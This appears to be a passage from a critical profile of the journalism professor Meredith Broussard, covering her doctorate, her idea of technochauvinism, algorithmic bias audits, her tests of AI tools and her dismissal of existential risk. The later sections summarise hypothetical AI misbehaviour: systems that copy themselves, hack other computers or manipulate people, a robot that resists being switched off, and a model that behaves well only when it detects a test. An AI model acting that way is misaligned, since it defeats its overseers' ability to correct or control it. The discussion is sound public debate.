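In a new field, though, this rule can keep out everyone who knows the subject. The Knight Foundation, a large American funder of journalism, got around it by funding professorships that universities could give to working journalists. In 2016, for example, Syracuse University appointed Jodi Upton of USA Today to one (Loughlin, 2016, *USA Today's Upton to Take Position as Knight Chair*). Many Knight professors had only a bachelor's degree, according to Broussard. She thinks they were extremely good at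 teaching data skills and at making numbers a normal part of a journalism course. But their job didn't include changing the rules for tenure or academic publishing, so younger data journalists still had to meet standards written for other kinds of work.

Broussard was one of them. When she sent computational work to academic journals, few reviewers could judge both the code and the scholarship. In a 2016 paper in Digital Journalism, she argued that journalism departments should count computational work towards tenure and that scholars should make their code reproducible, so that others can run it on the same data and get the same result. In her thesis, she limited the tenure proposal to "truly novel code" and suggested that departments also consider whether an investigation changed a policy.

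The two proposals depend on each other. A tenure committee can't judge code it can't see, and code that stops running after three years is poor evidence for a promotion decision that may come after six. But Broussard hasn't always met her own standard. She held back the server side of Bailiwick, and she usually publishes no code for stories in which she reverse-engineers other people's software. There can be good reasons for this, but other researchers can't rerun that work.

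NYU promoted Broussard in about 2019, which shows that a data journalist could be promoted without a PhD. The promotion isn't evidence that her code counted, because by then she had also published a book with a university press, and committees have long known how to judge such books.

### The Westminster doctorate

The University of Westminster in London published Broussard's thesis on April 14, 2025. She earned a PhD by published work, which is awarded for existing publications and a commentary that ties them together. Her thesis consisted of *Artificial Unintelligence*, *More Than a Glitch* and a commentary of about 36 pages, half of which is a test of Google's NotebookLM on the first book. Pieter Verdegem advised her.

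She left her coding projects, journalism and academic articles out of the portfolio. Leaving out the code was slightly odd for someone who had argued that code should count as scholarship, though two chapters of *Artificial Unintelligence* are about software she built. Broussard had been publishing research for more than a decade, so it isn't clear what a beginner's training would have added, though a strict defender of the PhD might object that this route rewards work already done and provides less training.

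In the thesis, she also returns to the programme she had mentioned at her interview. Students would first take classes in spreadsheets, data visualisation, collecting and cleaning data, and basic programming. They would also study the history of data journalism and the economics of investigations, then carry out a large investigation that produced new findings. The early classes sound more like part of a master's degree, and she doesn't mention statistics, so the investigation would have to supply most of the advanced work.

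It would also be expensive. In spring 2024 her class of 22 students worked with Proof News, an investigative start-up, to test five chatbots on questions about the US election. More than half the answers were inaccurate. The work took 26 people a combined 320 hours, not counting the time spent building the test software. A doctoral student working alone would need about eight full-time weeks. Broussard hasn't decided whether NYU should start a programme, and planned to look first at a new PhD in AI and journalism at the University of Surrey.

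NYU made her a full professor at about the same time or soon afterwards. The University of Mississippi (2025) still called her an associate professor in April 2025, but Data & Society, a research institute that she advises, listed her as a full professor by June 2026. The doctorate may have helped, though she had also published a second book by then.

The thesis lists three projects for the near future. One was an article on auditing medical algorithms, such as those that help decide who can get a kidney transplant. It is probably the piece on medical systems and racial injustice that NYU dates to March 2025. With Data & Society, she was studying school algorithms that target marginalised groups, and planned to write standard criteria for reviewing them. She was also working with the International Anti-Corruption Court, a body still drafting its founding treaty, to see whether machine learning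 could detect large-scale corruption across borders. As of September 2026, her NYU page listed no publications after April 2025.

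## What she concludes about AI, and where others disagree

Broussard's central claim is that people trust computers too much. In *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), she coined the word "technochauvinism" for the assumption that technological solutions are better than others. She argues for using the right tool for the task. In her thesis, she writes that this is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book in the hands of a child on a parent's lap.

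Broussard's investigation of Philadelphia's missing textbooks made her wonder why schools were spending so much on classroom technology when books were cheap and, in her view, worked well.

Few people would say that computers are always better, so the word "technochauvinism" is more useful as a reminder than as an accusation. Buyers can use it to remind themselves to compare the computer with the best option that doesn't involve one, including the cost of upkeep. A school that still buys laptops after making this comparison isn't being technochauvinist, but a critic who rejects them without making it is prejudging the question too, this time against computers.

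The book won a PROSE award, which American publishers give for scholarly works, and the Hacker Prize of the Society for the History of Technology. It has appeared in seven other languages. By the time of her thesis, Broussard had found 375 scholarly publications that used her term. Wilson (2018), in *Review of Artificial Unintelligence*, called it the best book he had read on the subject and wanted every programmer to read it. Heath (2021) highlighted its argument that people and computers should work together, each doing what they do best.

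Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, praised the book but found its tone sometimes moralistic. She thought Broussard blamed Silicon Valley too much for wider social problems, for example by linking its drug culture to the national opioid crisis. Fletcher Forum's *Book Review* criticized Broussard for describing the limits of AI but saying little about where its development should go.

### Bias and audits

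Broussard gave a fuller answer in *More Than a Glitch* (2023). A glitch is a temporary fault that a programmer can fix. She argues that racism, sexism and ableism in software are often worse than glitches, because they come from the society that produced the data and the rules.

One of her examples is a measure of kidney health called eGFR, which helps determine when a patient can join the transplant list. Until recently, doctors used formulas that gave black patients a higher score than white patients with the same blood test result, on the false assumption that black people have more muscle. One common formula multiplied a black patient's score by 1.159. American patients generally qualify for the list when their score falls to 20. A black patient who scored 18 before the adjustment would end up with 20.9 and have to wait until her kidneys got worse, while a white patient who scored 18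 would qualify.

Broussard told The Markup that an AI system built on that formula, which is not itself AI, would repeat the error. The American transplant network banned race-based formulas in 2022, which shows that once people know a bias exists, they can sometimes remove it by changing one line of arithmetic.

Usually the bias is harder to see. A machine learning program finds patterns in past decisions and uses them to make new ones, so it can repeat a bank's old prejudices. *How to approach AI for investigative reporting* (2023), an account of a talk she gave in Zurich, lists her advice to journalists, including to assume that AI discriminates by default. This is a good way for a reporter to choose what to investigate, but the reporter still needs evidence. A lender may reject more applicants from one group because of bias or because of differences in income and debt, and a reporter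 has to compare similar applicants to find out which.

Her main remedy is the algorithmic audit, which she had already recommended to Congress. In Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, she distinguishes internal audits from external ones. A company's own staff can examine the model, the code and the data it learned from. Outside reporters usually have only the inputs and outputs, and must infer how the system works. This is harder than she makes it sound, because two quite different programs can produce the same results. An external audit can show that a system treats groups differently, but often can't show why.

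In a review titled *More than a Glitch*, the science writer Brian Clegg (2023) thought Broussard contradicted herself by first arguing that fixing bias isn't enough, because software doesn't understand people's circumstances, and then recommending audits to find and fix bias. He also thought the book focused too much on the United States and that some of its statements were poorly supported. Broussard had written that people consistently overestimate how much of the world is like them, but Clegg pointed to British data showing that white people underestimate how much of the country is white.

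Broussard has a partial answer to the contradiction. She told Undark that if an audit finds software biased enough to be discriminatory, maybe nobody should use it. Audits could therefore separate systems worth repairing, like the kidney formula, from those to scrap, like software that predicts who will commit crimes. But she doesn't give a rule for telling them apart, and a company that has paid for a system will nearly always prefer to repair it.

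Most reviewers were more favourable than Clegg. Sim (2024), in *More than a Glitch*, called the book thought-provoking and comprehensive. The book was a finalist for a PROSE award and won a business book award from getAbstract, a company that summarises books. Penguin Random House says the Financial Times included it among the best technology books of summer 2023.

### Trying the technology herself

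Broussard often makes her case by using a technology and describing what happens. In 2007 she rode in a self-driving car that a University of Pennsylvania team had built for a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The computer "almost killed me in a Boeing parking lot", she wrote in 2018. The story shows how badly one prototype could fail, but the ride had taken place eleven years earlier, and she acknowledged that the technology had improved a lot since.

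Her second trial began with a note in her medical chart that an AI had read her scan. She forgot about it during treatment for breast cancer, but after she recovered, she ran her mammograms through an open-source cancer detector to see if it would find what had been obvious to her doctor.

The software detected Broussard's cancer. She told Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, that the result was just one two-dimensional picture with the suspicious spot circled, plus a score from zero to one. She realised that she had expected more, at least a humanlike diagnosis that took account of her whole medical record. The interview's title is misleading, since her doctor had diagnosed her long before.

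Broussard's trial is a good way to show readers what such software produces, but not how accurate it is. A program that circled something on every mammogram would also have found her cancer, but it would have frightened thousands of healthy women. A Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, is much better evidence of accuracy. Radiologists who used AI found at least as many cancers as the usual pairs of radiologists without it, and had 44 percent less reading to do. This fits Broussard's prediction that AI would not replace radiologists within a few years, though it suggests that screening may need fewer of them.

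In the third trial, on October 8, 2024, Broussard uploaded *Artificial Unintelligence* to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents, and asked for a summary of each chapter. She expected it to do well because the book had been included without her permission in a dataset that companies commonly used to train AI, so the model behind NotebookLM had probably been trained on it.

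She judged NotebookLM's first summaries adequate or nearly so, but they contained a mistake. In the book she describes kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom every week and always get the total slightly wrong, because they are still learning to count. She calls them "kindergarten pocket data collectors". NotebookLM described them as collecting pocket money.

Broussard attributes the mistake to the fact that a language model predicts likely words, and "pocket money" is a much more common phrase than "pocket data". She checked this on Google Trends, which measures searches. That makes her explanation plausible, but a better test would be to change the phrase in the book, rerun the summary several times and see whether the mistake went away.

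The footnotes she clicked also led to unrelated passages. When she asked NotebookLM to critique the summaries, it suggested using less bold type, although it had added the bold type itself. The flat, repetitive prose bored her, and she preferred her own summary. Hers covered six chapters in just over two pages, while NotebookLM used ten pages for the whole book, though she had asked it for thirteen separate summaries and set no length limit.

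Broussard admits she preferred her own summary because she wrote it. A fairer judge would be a reader who hadn't seen the book and didn't know who wrote each summary. The result is also out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because NotebookLM then ran on Gemini 1.5 and Google had reached Gemini 4 by late 2026.

### Has AI outgrown her description of it?

In 2018 Broussard divided AI into narrow AI, which means systems built for particular tasks, and general AI, which means a hypothetical system with the full range of human mental abilities. She wrote that narrow AI "is what we have" and that computer scientists had given up on general AI in the 1990s.

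The second claim was wrong even then. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, were openly trying to build general AI. She also wrote that general AI was now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence, a name researchers normally use for programs that follow written rules, such as the expert systems she adapted for her own reporting software.

Later events also count against the first claim. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, also appeared that month and was made with AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's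 code contributions, according to an Infobae report on Anthropic's securities filing.

Each of these models can work on a proof, write software and summarise a book. They weren't built for one task, so they aren't narrow in Broussard's sense, though they lack some human abilities. In 2019 Aggarwal noticed that the book didn't explicitly discuss transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to do another. Transfer learning turned out to be how AI became much less narrow, though leaving it out seemed a minor technical omission at the time.

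Broussard was also too pessimistic about self-driving cars. In 2018 she wrote that they still fundamentally didn't work as well as a human brain and that a self-driving school bus was guaranteed to crash. Wilson expected Google's self-driving car to fail like Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles. Instead the project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Waymo has shown that a computer can handle ordinary city traffic well enough to run a commercial taxi service, though its cars work in areas the company has chosen and mapped, so they don't prove that a computer could drive a school bus anywhere. Her alternative, spending more on public transport, is still worth considering, because even a city with excellent robotaxis can be better off with more buses.

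These are her views from 2018, and she may no longer hold all of them. In 2023 she told Vo that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were an impressive scientific achievement and fun "for the first 20 minutes". She was willing to believe they were useful for something but didn't yet know what. When she returned to the podcast Keen On America in 2024, the host summarised her as saying that AI was dramatically disrupting the world while still spreading stupidity and inequality. In her 2025 thesis, she called generative AI "nifty" but said it had a long way to go before it wrote anything better than mediocre prose.

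She was still discussing technochauvinism in April 2026. The notes to The Tech Humanist Show's *More Than A Glitch* (2026) list the AI hype cycle, false answers from generative AI and the environmental cost of data centres among the topics of her interview. But the publications on her NYU page don't include a new account of general AI.

Broussard's best argument is that computers are very good at mathematical decisions and not as good at social ones, as she told Undark in 2023. A computer can check every line of a proof, but no similar check can establish whether a family deserves public housing or a prisoner should get parole. People disagree about what would count as the right answer, and a more capable model doesn't remove that disagreement.

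### Is AI an existential threat?

Broussard wrote in her thesis that she usually goes out of her way to help people understand that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". She was objecting to a line in NotebookLM's summary about technology threatening our lives, which she found needlessly dramatic. She made the remark in passing, but she has said similar things for years, often telling audiences that AI is complicated, beautiful maths and not the Terminator.

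Broussard's argument that AI is just maths is a good reply to people who get their idea of AI from films. It doesn't address the concerns of the researchers who are worried about AI, because they think it can be dangerous even if it is only maths, as missile guidance software is.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed the May 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They set out their reasons with colleagues in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). Companies are racing to build systems that can act on their own and do most things better than people. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intended. If it pursued the wrong ones, it might copy itself, break into other computers or manipulate people to achieve them, and people might not notice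 until it was too late to stop it.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee can't do it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason.

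Each step could be wrong. Companies may fail to build systems that capable, or may learn to control them first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has a better objection than Broussard's. In a WIRED article of November 2026, summarised on the institute's *Press* page, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the rigorous methods that already exist in risk assessment. Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor list the ways it could fail and estimate how likely each one is, which nobody can do properly for an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

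But that makes the risk hard to measure without making it small. Broussard could reasonably say that nobody has shown AI to be an existential threat. Her flat claim that it isn't one needs an argument about future systems, which she hasn't given.

### Which harms should come first?

When Vo asked about the 2023 statement, Broussard replied that people should concentrate on "the real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". She mentioned a Rotterdam algorithm meant to detect welfare fraud. By her account, it only picked out recent immigrants, who probably needed the benefits badly. A prominent ally is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired in 2020 after she wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she discussed how AI entrenches bias and inequality, partly because it learns from an internet that represents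 "hegemonic views".

Defending this priority on the grounds that AI is too weak to threaten humanity gets harder every time AI improves, but Broussard has other arguments. She thinks many people who make technology portray it as mysterious and powerful because this helps them sell it and discourages the public from objecting. If she is right, talk of extinction may help sell AI. Some people who signed the statement run AI companies, but a sales motive doesn't explain why Hinton signed it, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

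Her strongest reason for dealing with discrimination now is that algorithms are already harming people. Someone who has lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm needs help however capable AI becomes. Better AI may even make the problem more urgent, because governments and companies will let it make more decisions about people.

The case for dealing with present injustices first is harder to make. If there is even a small chance that AI could kill everyone, preventing that could matter more than fixing any of them, and a government that waited for proof might act too late. Broussard's ranking therefore depends on her belief that the chance is negligible, which she has defended least.

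A government can work on both bias and dangerous abilities in AI. Auditors need access to a company's models, code and training data to find bias, and the same access would help researchers looking for dangerous abilities. But the two need different tests. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, and it wouldn't reveal whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Regulators would need specialists in each, and could run short of money for one or the other.

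The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has moved to a position between Broussard and the people she criticises. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, whose scepticism is close to hers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, says the book challenges the idea that algorithms can reliably predict who will be a good employee, fall ill or commit a crime.

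In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, much as Broussard separates mathematical decisions from social ones. They think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI's effects are felt, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

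They also call AI transformative. In 2023 Broussard gave "This new wave of AI is going to be transformative" as an example of technochauvinism.
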